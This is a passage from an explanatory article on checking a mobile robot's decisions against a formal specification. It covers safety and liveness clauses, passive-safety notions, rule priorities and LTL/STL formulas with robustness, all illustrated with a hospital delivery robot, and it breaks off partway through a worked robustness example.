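# Checking a Robot's Decisions Against a Written Specification of Safe and Effective Behaviour

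## What it means to check a robot's decisions

A mobile robot moves itself through a building, a street or some other space, and its software keeps choosing which way to head, how fast to drive, when to stop and how long to wait. To check those choices, engineers compare them with a specification, a written statement of the behaviour they require. They usually call this verification, which *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines as "the process of determining whether a system meets a set of requirements". A robot on an assembly line is fairly easy to verify because engineers control its surroundings and can predict every move, but a robot in a public corridor meets situations that nobody listed beforehand, and there are too many to test one by one.

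A specification covers a robot's tasks as well as its safety. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes it as a precise expression of what is "required, preferred, and prohibited". The paper's example is an indoor robot that must survey all the rooms periodically, recharge between rounds, take dirty cups to the kitchen and keep off an epoxy floor. The rule about the floor is a safety clause, which states that something harmful must never happen. The other rules are task clauses, which state what the robot must achieve, often by a deadline.

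### A delivery robot in a hospital

Hospitals already use robots that need both kinds of clause. Diligent Robotics has deployed its Moxi robot in more than 25 US hospitals, as The Robot Report noted in 2026, and Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center acquired three robots of another make, TUG, to carry medication from its pharmacy to a distant inpatient building. The example here is an imaginary robot of this type, with round figures:

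- **Task clause:** it must cover a 60 m corridor within 90 s.
- **Safety clauses:** it must never be moving when it touches someone, and it must never enter a closed ward.
- **The robot:** it accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a new decision every 0.05 s.
- **The people:** they walk at up to 1 m/s.

If the robot starts from rest, cruises at speed *v* and stops at the far end, the trip takes 60/*v* + *v* seconds. To meet the 90 s deadline, it must cruise at about 0.67 m/s or faster, even in an empty corridor. At 1 m/s the trip takes 61 s, which leaves 29 s for waiting, and each full stop takes up one of those seconds in addition to the wait itself. Braking from 1 m/s takes one second and half a metre. A person walking towards the robot covers a metre in that second, so the robot has to start braking when the gap is still a little over 1.5 m. The robot makes 1,800 decisions in 90 s,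 and across them it has to avoid both braking late, which may mean hitting someone, and braking at every shadow, which will make it miss the deadline.

The requirement is worded as "never be moving when it touches someone" because a person can always walk into a robot that is standing still, and no driving rule can prevent that. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the established name passive safety for this requirement, which allows a collision only when a moving obstacle runs into the stationary robot.

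### Where the decisions happen

Leahy and colleagues split the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" into what the robot perceives, what it decides and how it executes the decision. The hospital robot can be divided the same way. Its sensing software turns raw readings into an estimate of where the walls and people are. It determines whether a shape by the wall is a person or a linen trolley, and although that isn't a choice of action, every later choice depends on it. The deciding layer chooses the action, such as taking this corridor or the longer way round, or waiting behind a bed instead of driving on. Motor control turns the chosen action into speed commands through much smaller decisions. At 0.8 m/s, the robot can either hold its speed for the next 0.05 s or brake, which would slow it to 0.75 m/s by its next decision.

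Until about 1985, most researchers had robots sense, plan and act in strict sequence, according to Gat (1998) in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Planning was slow, and the robot carried on with its plan even if the world had changed in the meantime. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its emergency stop. In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed replacing plans with layers of simple, fast reactions. The robots that followed reacted quickly but were unreliable at longer jobs. Around 1991 at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at a three-layer compromise: a fast controller that ties sensors to motors, a slow deliberator that plans ahead, and a sequencer between them that picks which behaviour to run next.

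Current software keeps much of that division. Nav2 is an open-source navigation package for robots. Its *Navigation Concepts* page describes a planner that computes a route, a controller that follows it, and a "behaviour tree" of tasks that calls on each in turn. If the robot gets stuck, recovery behaviours make it back up, spin in place or call an operator. The default controller rate on Nav2's *Controller Server* page is 20 times a second, the same 0.05 s interval as in the hospital. Nav2 also lets an operator mark keep-out zones on the map, "where robots will never enter", according to its documentation. This is the right feature for the closed ward, but a check has to establish whether a particular robot actually stays out.

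Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, suggest a different check for each layer of a robot: formal verification (mathematical checking against a logical statement) for high-level choices, mathematical analysis with simulated tests for continuous control, and tests in real surroundings for hardware. They also propose verifying the choices themselves and leaving their real-world effects to other methods. For a search-and-rescue robot, they verify that whenever it believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot's sensors may miss a survivor under rubble, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster still consider the decision correct because it was the best one given the information available.

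This distinction helps to locate faults. If the hospital robot hits a visitor whom its sensors missed behind a trolley, investigators should examine the sensing rather than the braking rule. But the safety clause concerns actual contact rather than the robot's beliefs about it, so a check of the choices alone must come with separate evidence about the sensors. Fisher and colleagues also treat the accuracy of the system's beliefs as a separate subject for analysis, and their article covers only the choices.

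### Runs, policies, models and assumptions

A policy is the rule that turns the robot's observations into decisions. People may program it by hand, or a learning algorithm may produce it. A run is one execution of the robot under its policy, in simulation or in reality, recorded as a sequence of states over time. For the hospital robot, a state might include its position and speed, the position of everyone nearby, and the time.

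A robot's policy meets its specification if every run it can produce is one the specification accepts. This definition carries over from work on computer programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce is in the set. One unacceptable run, called a counterexample, is therefore enough to show that a policy fails, but a thousand acceptable runs don't show that it passes, because the next one could be unacceptable.

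Nobody can inspect every run of a physical machine, so many checks use a model, a simplified mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings. A crude model of the corridor is a 60 m line with one point for the robot and one for a person, each with a position and a speed. This model omits wet floors and worn brakes. A result about a model applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model matches the robot and its surroundings.

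Assumptions are the stated conditions under which the clauses have to hold, such as the 1 m/s limit on walking speed. Mitsch and colleagues make a similar assumption, letting obstacles move in any way below a known top speed. Without such a limit, somebody could sprint into the robot before it had time to brake, and the robot could not satisfy the safety clause at any useful speed.

### Why one specification needs both kinds of clause

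A robot that never leaves its charging station meets every safety clause, because it touches nobody while moving and enters no closed ward. A robot can also meet the task clause by driving down the corridor at 1 m/s regardless of who is in the way, since it arrives after 61 s if collisions do not slow it down. Mitsch and colleagues describe the same two trivial controllers and add that the difficulty lies in designing a nontrivial one.

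The two kinds of clause can also conflict. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014), a paper on specifications that no robot could carry out, describes a robot that must reach the far end of a hallway but may not pass through one region while it senses a person. If the person stays put, the robot can keep moving forever without reaching its goal, a failure known as livelock. In a deadlock, it has no permitted move left. A better policy would not help in either case, so the specification has to change, for instance by adding an assumption that people eventually move on. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), on robot supervisors that a computer generates from a specification, stresses that whether any suitable supervisor exists depends critically on such assumptions. For the hospital robot, "eventually" is too weak, because somebody who stands in the way for a minute uses up more than twice the 29 seconds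 it has to spare.

Computer scientists have technical names for the two sides, safety and liveness, which go back to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport on programs that run several processes at once. Informally, a safety property is that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property is that some "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider made this exact:

- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
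- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

Once the robot has rolled into someone, nothing it does later removes the violation. If the clause were only "reach the far end eventually", a robot that had stood still for three hours could still comply. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, therefore distinguishes safety from liveness by whether watching a finite part of a run can expose a violation, which is always possible for safety and never for liveness.

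Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. The safety part allows all the runs that never go irretrievably wrong. Some of these runs still fail to satisfy the original property, such as one in which a robot stays out of the ward but never finishes its task. The liveness part excludes exactly those runs. Any requirement that can be judged run by run can therefore be split into "never do this" and "get that done", whether or not its author wrote it that way.

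A deadline can make a task clause a safety property as well. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) point out that a plain "eventually" puts no limit on the wait, while designers who write it usually have some limit in mind. If the hospital robot must arrive within 90 s and has not done so, nothing it does later can repair the run. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a promise of something good within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, the 90-second clause is a safety property, provided the recorded states include the clock. It is still a task clause, because that term refers to its purpose, which is to get the medicine delivered. The deadline is useful in practice because a recorded run can then show that a robot that never moves has violated the clause.

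### Verification and validation

A robot can meet its specification and still be a nuisance. Suppose the hospital robot stops for 20 s across the doorway of an operating theatre, lets someone pass, and delivers after 82 s. It has broken no clause. The fault lies with whoever wrote the specification and didn't include a clause about blocking doorways.

*A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether an implementation is consistent with its specification, while validation checks whether a system meets its users' real needs, which takes human judgement and leaves room for disagreement. Pezzè and Young call a system dependable if it passes verification and useful if it meets its actual goals. Specifications contain mistakes because people write them. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference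 between verification and validation as two questions, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

Not all writers use "verification" and "validation" in the same way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "validation" to mean searching for violations of a specification, which Pezzè and Young would call verification. *Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses "validation" as an umbrella term. "Verification" here has Pezzè and Young's meaning.

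### Four ways of checking, and who does it

Engineers can judge runs by recording the robot in simulation or in a real corridor and scoring each recording against the clauses. They can search a model with a program that tries every choice the modelled robot and people could make and returns a counterexample if it finds one. They can prove a rule of motion, such as a condition for when to brake, correct for all speeds and distances. They can also monitor the robot in operation with a program that compares the robot's behaviour with the specification and substitutes a fallback action, usually braking, when it rejects a choice.

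Mitsch and colleagues regard testing, simulation and proof as complementary. Tests run the robot in real conditions but show correctness only for the scenarios tried. A proof covers every possible execution of a model, though it cannot show that the model is realistic.

Many of these methods existed before they were used on robots. According to Tumova and colleagues, computer scientists developed model search, theorem proving and temporal logic (a formal language for statements about order and time), while control theorists developed methods for guaranteeing that a moving system stays within bounds. Roboticists have since applied such methods widely. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2019 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, lists case studies on surgical robots, driverless cars, underwater vehicles, a satellite and robot footballers. People in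 industry and government work on the subject as well as academics. Leahy and colleagues, who write for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, include staff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Thales, Renault and the US Naval Research Laboratory. Their recommendations begin with the requirements, because nobody can verify a robot until what it should do has been written down precisely and completely.

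## Writing down what counts as safe and what counts as getting the job done

To write the hospital robot's specification, an engineer would start with two lists. The first covers hazards: the robot could hit a patient, carry an infection out of a closed ward, or block a doorway when a bed has to come through. The second covers what the robot is for: it should deliver medicine, do so on time, and not often need a porter to rescue it. The engineer then has to word each item so that two people watching the same recording would agree on whether the robot met it. Standards and codes of conduct can supply some of the wording, but the engineer still has to define words like "close" with numbers, state what the robot may assume about other people, and decide which clause takes priority when two conflict.

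### What "no collisions" can mean

A "no collisions" clause is harder to write than it looks, because no robot can prevent every collision and the clause has to specify which ones count against it. Mitsch and colleagues informally call a robot safe if no collision can happen that is the robot's fault. They define four versions of this idea, which assign blame differently.

| Notion | The robot's duty | Assumption about obstacles | Collisions blamed on the obstacle |
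|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch a stationary obstacle | They never move | None |
| Passive safety | Never touch any obstacle while moving | They keep below a known top speed | Any that happen while the robot is standing still |
| Passive friendly safety | Passive safety, and stop only where obstacles still have room to stop too | Their top speed, weakest braking and slowest reaction are known | Those the obstacle could have avoided by braking |
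| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety towards everything in view, and always able to stop inside the area in view | They keep below a known top speed | As for passive safety, plus any in which the obstacle comes from outside the robot's view |

If the hospital robot drives into a parked linen trolley in front of it, it is at fault under all four. The robot's clause so far amounts to passive safety. If every robot and every obstacle kept to that, there would be no collisions, but nothing guarantees that hospital visitors will.

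Suppose the robot crosses in front of a porter who is pushing a heavy bed, and stops there. It is standing still when the bed hits it, so it satisfies passive safety even though the porter could not have avoided the collision. Mitsch and colleagues describe this loophole as letting the robot "go kamikaze". Passive friendly safety closes the loophole by requiring the robot to leave enough room for the bed to stop. But somebody must then supply figures for how slowly a porter might react and how weakly a bed might brake, and the robot must keep larger distances.

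Passive orientation safety deals with people behind the robot. A nurse walking at 1 m/s can catch up with a robot moving at 0.7 m/s and bump into it, which violates passive safety because the robot was moving. To avoid that, the robot would have to stop whenever someone came up close behind, even if driving on would take it out of their way. Under passive orientation safety, the robot is responsible only for the area its sensors cover. It must also be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path, since something may be standing just beyond the edge. Mitsch and colleagues recommend this notion for structured places such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where a vehicle is going and what it can sense. It suits a hospital less well, because a patient can't be expected to know which way a robot's sensors point.

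A hospital that moves many beds might well want the friendly version instead of plain passive safety, at the price of those extra figures.

### Borrowing rules from the Highway Code

People already follow written rules in many of the places where robots move, and the most thoroughly studied are the rules of the road. The UK Highway Code contains several hundred rules and guidelines, all addressed to human readers with common sense. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, worked out a procedure for turning them into assertions. An assertion is a logical expression that a program evaluates against data on the vehicle and its surroundings, returning a pass or a fail. The assertions come in four types, and all but the first refer to a particular moment in the recording:

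- An invariant must hold at every step. The hospital robot's ban on entering a closed ward is an invariant.
- An execution condition must hold at the chosen moment itself. At the moment a car starts to overtake, for instance, it must be far enough from any oncoming vehicle.
- A precondition must hold beforehand. When a car crosses into a motorway exit lane, its indicator should have been on without a break for, say, the previous five seconds.
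- A postcondition must hold afterwards. Once a car starts indicating for an exit, it should enter the exit lane within a set time, or else it was signalling too early or by mistake.

The simpler way to produce an assertion is direct translation. Harper and colleagues demonstrate it on part of Rule 163, which says that drivers who are overtaking should "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake". They first isolate that single instruction, because each instruction needs its own check and a whole rule can easily need five to ten. They then rephrase it as a question about something an outside observer could measure: is the gap to the vehicle ahead smaller than some set distance as the car begins to cross the centre line?

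The rule gives no distance, so Harper and colleagues chose the car's thinking distance plus its braking distance, which would let it slow down safely if an emergency arose just as it pulled out. That comes to about 22 m at 30 mph, based on the curve they fitted to the Code's table of stopping distances.

The third step is to write the logical statement, keeping its wording as close as possible to the question. At every time step when the car's outline overlaps the centre line, its distance to the vehicle it is overtaking must be greater than the combined thinking and braking distance. Finally, people review the statement by hand, which Harper and colleagues say is the only practical way to confirm that it matches the rule.

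Even this statement needs review. The question was about the start of the manoeuvre, but the car's outline overlaps the centre line again when it moves back in, with the other vehicle now close behind it. A program that applied the statement literally would report a failure in an overtaking manoeuvre that nobody would object to.

Other rules need a model before anyone can write the logic. Under Rule 162, drivers should make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking. The distance needed depends on the speeds of three vehicles and on how quickly the driver intends to overtake, so a fixed distance won't work. Harper and colleagues therefore split the manoeuvre into pulling out, passing and cutting in, and derived a formula for how far away an oncoming vehicle has to be at the start. They tested the formula on simulated overtaking.

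Neither method works for some parts of the Code. Another part of Rule 163 warns drivers not to assume that they can simply follow a vehicle that is already overtaking. Measuring a car's position does not show whether its software made that assumption. The advice to look in the mirrors and the blind spot first has the same problem, since only the vehicle's own software could report whether it had done so. Harper and colleagues did not attempt assertions of this kind, because no standard exists for how a vehicle should report its reasoning.

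Even a check on something measurable can be wrong if testers don't know the robot's plan. If they don't know whether a car has planned a relaxed or a brisk manoeuvre, they may have to assume the relaxed one, which needs more clear road. They will then record violations in manoeuvres that were safe.

*Mind the Gaps* (2025) reports a similar limit. The project translated the Code's junction rules (170 to 183) into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process as logic, and kept the wording close to the original so that people and vehicles might one day share a single text. But most of the other rules describe how a good driver behaves and contain few explicit duties or bans, so their terms are much harder to define. Researchers have had more success with sharply defined rules. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction,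 and Planning* (2025), they have encoded right of way and traffic lights in temporal logic and mechanically verified a safe-distance rule.

A check can also fire in the wrong context. A check for smooth braking fails automatically when a car has to accelerate, and motorway rules make no sense in a town. Harper and colleagues point to the usual form of assertions in computer hardware testing, where each one has a setting, a trigger and an expectation: under these conditions, if this happens, then that must follow. The hospital robot's checks need the same three parts. A check that simply said "It never stands still for long" would fire every time the robot had delivered its medicine and parked.

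### Saying what counts as arriving

The instruction "Deliver the medicine" doesn't specify where the robot must stop, by when, or what it should do if somebody is in the way. Mitsch and colleagues treat a robot as having reached a waypoint when it stops inside a region around it. The region must be large enough for the robot to stop in at its approach speed. This limits the robot's speed near the goal, which they compare to trains slowing down as they enter a station. The hospital robot needs 0.5 m to brake from 1 m/s and travels another 5 cm before its next decision, so a one-metre region centred on the delivery point is long enough.

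A specification can also grade arrival by degree. The driving benchmark in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) includes a progress rule that requires a car to reach its target region before the simulation ends. A car that fails is scored on the closest it came to the region, so one that stopped just short does better than one that never set off.

A deadline limits the total time but not how the robot spends it. On a quiet day, the hospital robot could stop for 25 s for no reason and still cover the corridor in 86 s. Harper and colleagues suggest using assertions to measure this aspect of performance too. Their example is a self-driving taxi that must complete a minimum number of paid journeys a day to stay in business. An overly cautious taxi waits at gaps in the traffic that it could safely use. The equivalent assertion for the hospital robot limits how long it stands still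 when the way ahead is clear.

A specification can't sensibly require a robot to get past someone who refuses to move. Mitsch and colleagues want the writer of a specification to settle three matters before requiring the robot to reach its goal. The first is how much interference the robot has to cope with. For example, people may cross its path but not trap it in a corner. The second is whether its goal is compatible with everyone else's, since two robots can't both occupy the same spot indefinitely. The third is how far a detour may take it from its goal, because going round an obstacle sometimes means driving in the wrong direction first. They suggest allowing an obstacle to block the way for a limited time, provided it doesn't turn straight back after moving off. If others break these conditions, the specification can instead require only "reasonable effort".

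Someone then has to define "reasonable effort", because otherwise any behaviour could count as it. A usable definition for the hospital is that the robot must try another route or call a porter after 20 s of obstruction. The assumption about obstruction needs just as much care. If it rules out every delay, the 90-second promise applies only to empty corridors, but if it allows a single 30 s wait, the robot cannot keep the promise because it has less than 30 s to spare.

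### When two clauses cannot both hold

Suppose the robot is halfway across the doorway of an operating theatre when somebody steps in front of it and stays there. If it stops, it blocks the doorway, and if it drives on, it hits a person. The writer of the specification can address such conflicts by stating in advance how much each clause matters. The alternative is to add an exception for each conflict, but Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider such lists cumbersome and often unmanageable because clauses can conflict in so many combinations.

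Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks to specify how nuTonomy's self-driving cars should behave, and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns a number to every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. If the rules form a single ranked list, the better of two outcomes is the one with the lower number on the highest rule where they differ, and the rules below that one don't affect the comparison.

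Numerical scores for violations are meant for situations in which the car has to break a rule. If a speed limit of 45 km/h counts only as kept or broken, driving at 46 km/h is as bad as driving at 90. Censi and colleagues therefore measure how long the car is over the limit, or multiply that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Their system rules out no outcome absolutely, so when every option is bad, the car takes the least bad one.

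In one of their experiments, the ranking of collisions changed which vehicle a car's planning software chose to hit. They made the software register that two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead and were approaching slowly. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and needed about 13 m to stop at the permitted braking rate of 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions were ranked equally, the planner swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave the car more distance in which to slow down. The researchers then ranked collisions that are the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others. With this ranking, the planner kept the car in its lane, on course to hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The impact would be faster, but the car would not be at fault.

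Both rankings are versions of "avoid collisions", and engineering can't settle which is right. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation should set such priorities about safety and liability after public debate.

A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. For instance, it can let each developer decide later whether a car passing a parked vehicle should stay in its lane or leave a wider gap. Halder and colleagues point out that, until someone decides, several options may be impossible to compare. Rulebooks can also grow long. In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including minor ones such as "do not scare farm animals".

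The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which the engineer gives each type of violation a weight and the robot picks the option with the lowest weighted total. Standard optimisation software handles this easily. But suppose the hospital robot's sum adds 100 points for each m/s of speed at contact with a person and one point for each second of lateness. Brushing against someone at 0.1 m/s adds 10 points and arriving 15 s late adds 15, so the robot chooses contact. Raising the first weight to 1,000 fixes this case, but the robot will still choose contact over being more than 100 s late. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, note that, outside special settings, any finite weighted sum permits such trades between priority levels. Halder and colleagues add that good weights vary between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret, so tuning them takes a lot of work.

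Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if each rule counts only as kept or broken. If three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, breaking the first adds 4 to the penalty, while breaking both of the others adds only 3. Chang and colleagues score driving software with powers of two in this way. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar construction to reduce the computation a car needs for planning. Planning with a strict ranking of N rules can require solving up to 2^N optimisation problems, or 64 for six rules, whereas this method always solves two. Its drawback is that the size of a violation does little more than break ties between plans.

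Strict rankings are also hard to compute when the size of violations matters. The standard method optimises the top rule, then the second without making the first any worse, and so on. Penlington and colleagues criticise this method as short-sighted because it settles each level without taking the lower ones into account, so it can get stuck with a poor solution. They instead use a weighted sum and gradually shrink the weights of the less important rules, so that the strict order emerges in the limit. Halder and colleagues round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and pack the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. Just as any number in the 300s is larger than any number in the 200s, a worse level on the top rule always outweighs any violations of the less important rules.

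In a strict ranking, a higher clause can stop lower ones from having any effect, and task clauses tend to sit near the bottom. If a higher clause penalises even the slightest risk, the robot can always improve its score by staying at its charging station, whatever the deadline. Thresholds prevent this. If a clause allows up to 5 s in a doorway, every plan within that limit scores zero on it, and lower clauses can decide between those plans. A ranking can therefore protect the task only if the robot can do its job while scoring zero on every clause ranked above the task. The ranking can still seem excessive once a threshold is exceeded. If the doorway clause ranks above the deadline, the robot will arrive ten minutes late rather than block a doorway for 6 s. A hospital that dislikes this would have to give the two clauses equal rank and weigh them against each other, which Censi and colleagues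 allow.

Chang and colleagues tested whether a ranking of driving rules agrees with human judgement. They formalised 19 rules, grouped them and ranked the groups, since 19 rules have more than 10^35 possible orders. They then compared the ranking with the choices people had made between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. The ranking matched people's choices about 81% of the time, which is good given that the typical individual judge agreed with the overall verdict only about 84% of the time. The data did not allow them to include the progress and comfort rules, so the figure is evidence only of how people rank safety and traffic rules against each other, not of how they weigh safety against reaching the destination.

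Chang and colleagues' results also show that a ranking depends on context and exact wording. A ranking for an ambulance on duty might reasonably put progress above staying on the correct side of the road. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the default ranking favoured swerving away, while most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. When the researchers checked only whether the centre of the car was on the correct side of the road, instead of its whole outline, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons.

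### The hospital robot's specification

A strict order is practical for the hospital robot because there are only six clauses and the most serious ones are easy to rank. The clauses appear here in order of priority.

Safety clauses:

1. The robot is never moving when it touches a person or an object.
2. No part of the robot ever enters a closed ward.
3. The robot never stands across a doorway for more than 5 s at a time.

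Task clauses:

4. Within 90 s of setting off, the robot stops within 0.5 m of the delivery point at the far end of the corridor.
5. Until it has arrived, the robot never stands still for more than 2 s while nothing is in its way.
6. If something has been in its way for 20 s without a break, the robot sets off along another open route or calls a porter within the next 5 s.

Assumptions:

- **A.** No person or object in the corridor moves faster than 1 m/s.
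- **B.** On any one trip, people and objects get in the robot's way at most five times, and for at most 20 s in total.

Something is "in its way" if it is on the robot's path and less than 2 m ahead. The 2 m is slightly more than the distance at which the robot, at full speed, has to start braking for someone walking towards it. Clause 1 is passive safety and makes no exception for people approaching from behind, so the robot needs sensors all round. Clause 3 fills the gap that let the robot block an operating theatre for 20 s without breaking any rule. It outranks clause 5, so the robot may wait short of a doorway until there is room on the far side. The 5 s is a guess that the theatre staff would have to confirm, and they may want to change it after seeing the robot in use.

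Assumption B makes the deadline achievable. Driving takes 61 s at 1 m/s, the waits add up to 20 s at most, and five extra stops add a second each. The total is 86 s, which leaves 4 s for slow restarts. The assumption applies only to clause 4. If a visitor stands in the corridor for a minute, assumption B fails and the robot no longer has to arrive within 90 s. The other five clauses still apply, and after 20 s clause 6 requires the robot to find another way or call for help.

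## Turning the clauses into formulas

A computer cannot check a recording against the words "never stands across a doorway", so an engineer has to restate each clause in a language with exact rules. For robots, that language is usually a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, builds formulas from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the robot is in the ward" that are true or false at any given moment. The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine propositions about a single moment. Four more operators connect that moment with later ones.

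| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` (next) | p is true at the next moment | `X moving`: the robot is moving at the next moment |
| `F p` (eventually) | p is true now or at some later moment | `F arrived`: the robot arrives sooner or later |
| `G p` (always) | p is true now and at every later moment | `G ¬ward`: the robot is never in the ward |
| `p U q` (until) | q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that | `¬doorway U clear`: the robot keeps out of the doorway until the far side is clear |

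Tumova and colleagues treat only "next" and "until" as basic operators. `F p` is short for "true until p", and `G p` is short for `¬F ¬p`, meaning that p never fails. Operators can be nested, so `G F p` means that p keeps recurring throughout the run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination for an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly. The robot must also stay out of the conference room when the room is busy and go to the break room at least once.

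The order of the symbols matters, and even experts get it wrong. In one example, Tumova and colleagues write "avoid the epoxy floor" as `¬G epoxy`, which rules out only a robot that stays on the epoxy forever. The formula should be `G ¬epoxy`.

The meaning of "next" depends on how the engineer divides a run into moments. In the same example, the formula `G (kitchen → X room)` requires the robot to go to the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen. This works if a new moment begins only when the robot changes rooms. The hospital robot's recordings have a new state every 0.05 s, so with them the formula would require the robot to get from one room to the other in that time.

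### Adding seconds and metres

LTL can specify the order of events but not how much time passes between them, so `F arrived` sets no deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds time intervals to the operators, so `F[0,90] p` means that p is true at some moment in the next 90 seconds. It also replaces atomic propositions with inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the distance to the delivery point is at most 0.5 m".

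This extra detail makes verification harder. Tumova and colleagues note that verification problems are generally decidable for LTL but undecidable for STL, so no program can determine, for every system and every STL formula, whether the system meets the formula. Checking a single recording is much easier, because a program only has to go through the recorded values.

The hospital robot's clauses need three measurements: its speed, the gap between its outline and the nearest person or object, and its distance from the delivery point. Speed sensors rarely read exactly zero, so `still` means a speed of at most 0.02 m/s. The term `obstructed` means that something is in the robot's way, as defined in the specification.

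1. **No contact while moving:** `G (gap > 0 ∨ still)`. At every moment, the robot is either clear of everything or standing still.
2. **Closed wards:** `G ((¬ward ∧ X ward) → X ¬closed)`. If the robot is outside the ward now and any part of it is inside at the next recorded state, the ward must be open at that state.
3. **Doorways:** `G F[0,5] ¬(doorway ∧ still)`. From any moment, the robot moves or is out of the doorway within 5 s.
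4. **Delivery:** `F[0,90] (distance ≤ 0.5 ∧ still)`. Within 90 s, the robot is standing still close enough to the delivery point.
5. **No idling:** `(F[0,2] ¬(still ∧ ¬obstructed)) W arrived`. Until it arrives, the robot never stands still for more than 2 s with a clear path.
6. **Getting help:** `G (G[0,20] obstructed → F[20,25] responding)`. If something is in the way for 20 s, then within the following 5 s the robot is responding to it.

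Writing the formulas requires decisions that the English left open. Clause 2 forbids *entering* a closed ward, which is a change from one state to the next. The simpler formula `G ¬(ward ∧ closed)` would also count it as a violation if the robot was already inside when the staff closed the ward. The formula therefore needs the "next" operator, which STL lacks, so clause 2 is an LTL formula about the recorded states.

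Clause 5 uses `W` ("weak until") because `p W q` allows p to stay true forever if q never comes true. Ordinary "until", written `U`, requires q to come true eventually, so a robot that a visitor permanently blocked would violate the rule against idling merely because it never arrived.

In clause 6, `responding` must be true for as long as the robot has an open call to a porter or is on another route. If it were true only at the moment the robot placed the call, the formula would require a new call at least every 5 s while the obstruction continued, because each new stretch of 20 s would trigger the rule again. It would also penalise a robot that called early, after 15 s.

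Each full formula puts its assumptions on the left of an arrow. The formula for the deadline is `(A ∧ B) → clause 4`, and the others have the form `A → clause`. Assumption B is awkward to write because STL has no operator that adds up separate stretches of time. The easiest solution is for the recording software to keep a running count of obstructions and a stopwatch for their total length. B then becomes `G[0,90] (count ≤ 5 ∧ stopwatch ≤ 20)`.

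### Robustness: by how much a run passes or fails

A formula gives a yes or no for each run, but an engineer also wants to know whether the robot passed comfortably or by a centimetre. Because STL formulas are built on measurements, a program can calculate this as a number called robustness. Tumova and colleagues give the rules, which work from the smallest parts of a formula upwards:

- For a single inequality, robustness is the margin. If the limit is "at least 0.6 m" and the distance is 0.8 m, it is +0.2.
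- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- For `p U q`, the program considers each moment at which q could come true and takes the smaller of q's value at that moment and p's lowest value up to then. The robustness is the largest of these results.

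The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A result of zero is inconclusive.

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 0.6 m from people and eventually get within 0.5 m of its goal. The 0.6 m limit is only for this example, as the hospital specification has no such clause. The formula is `G (person ≥ 0.6) ∧ F (goal ≤ 0.5)`. The recording contains six readings.

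| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest person (m) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Safety margin (m) | +1.8 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
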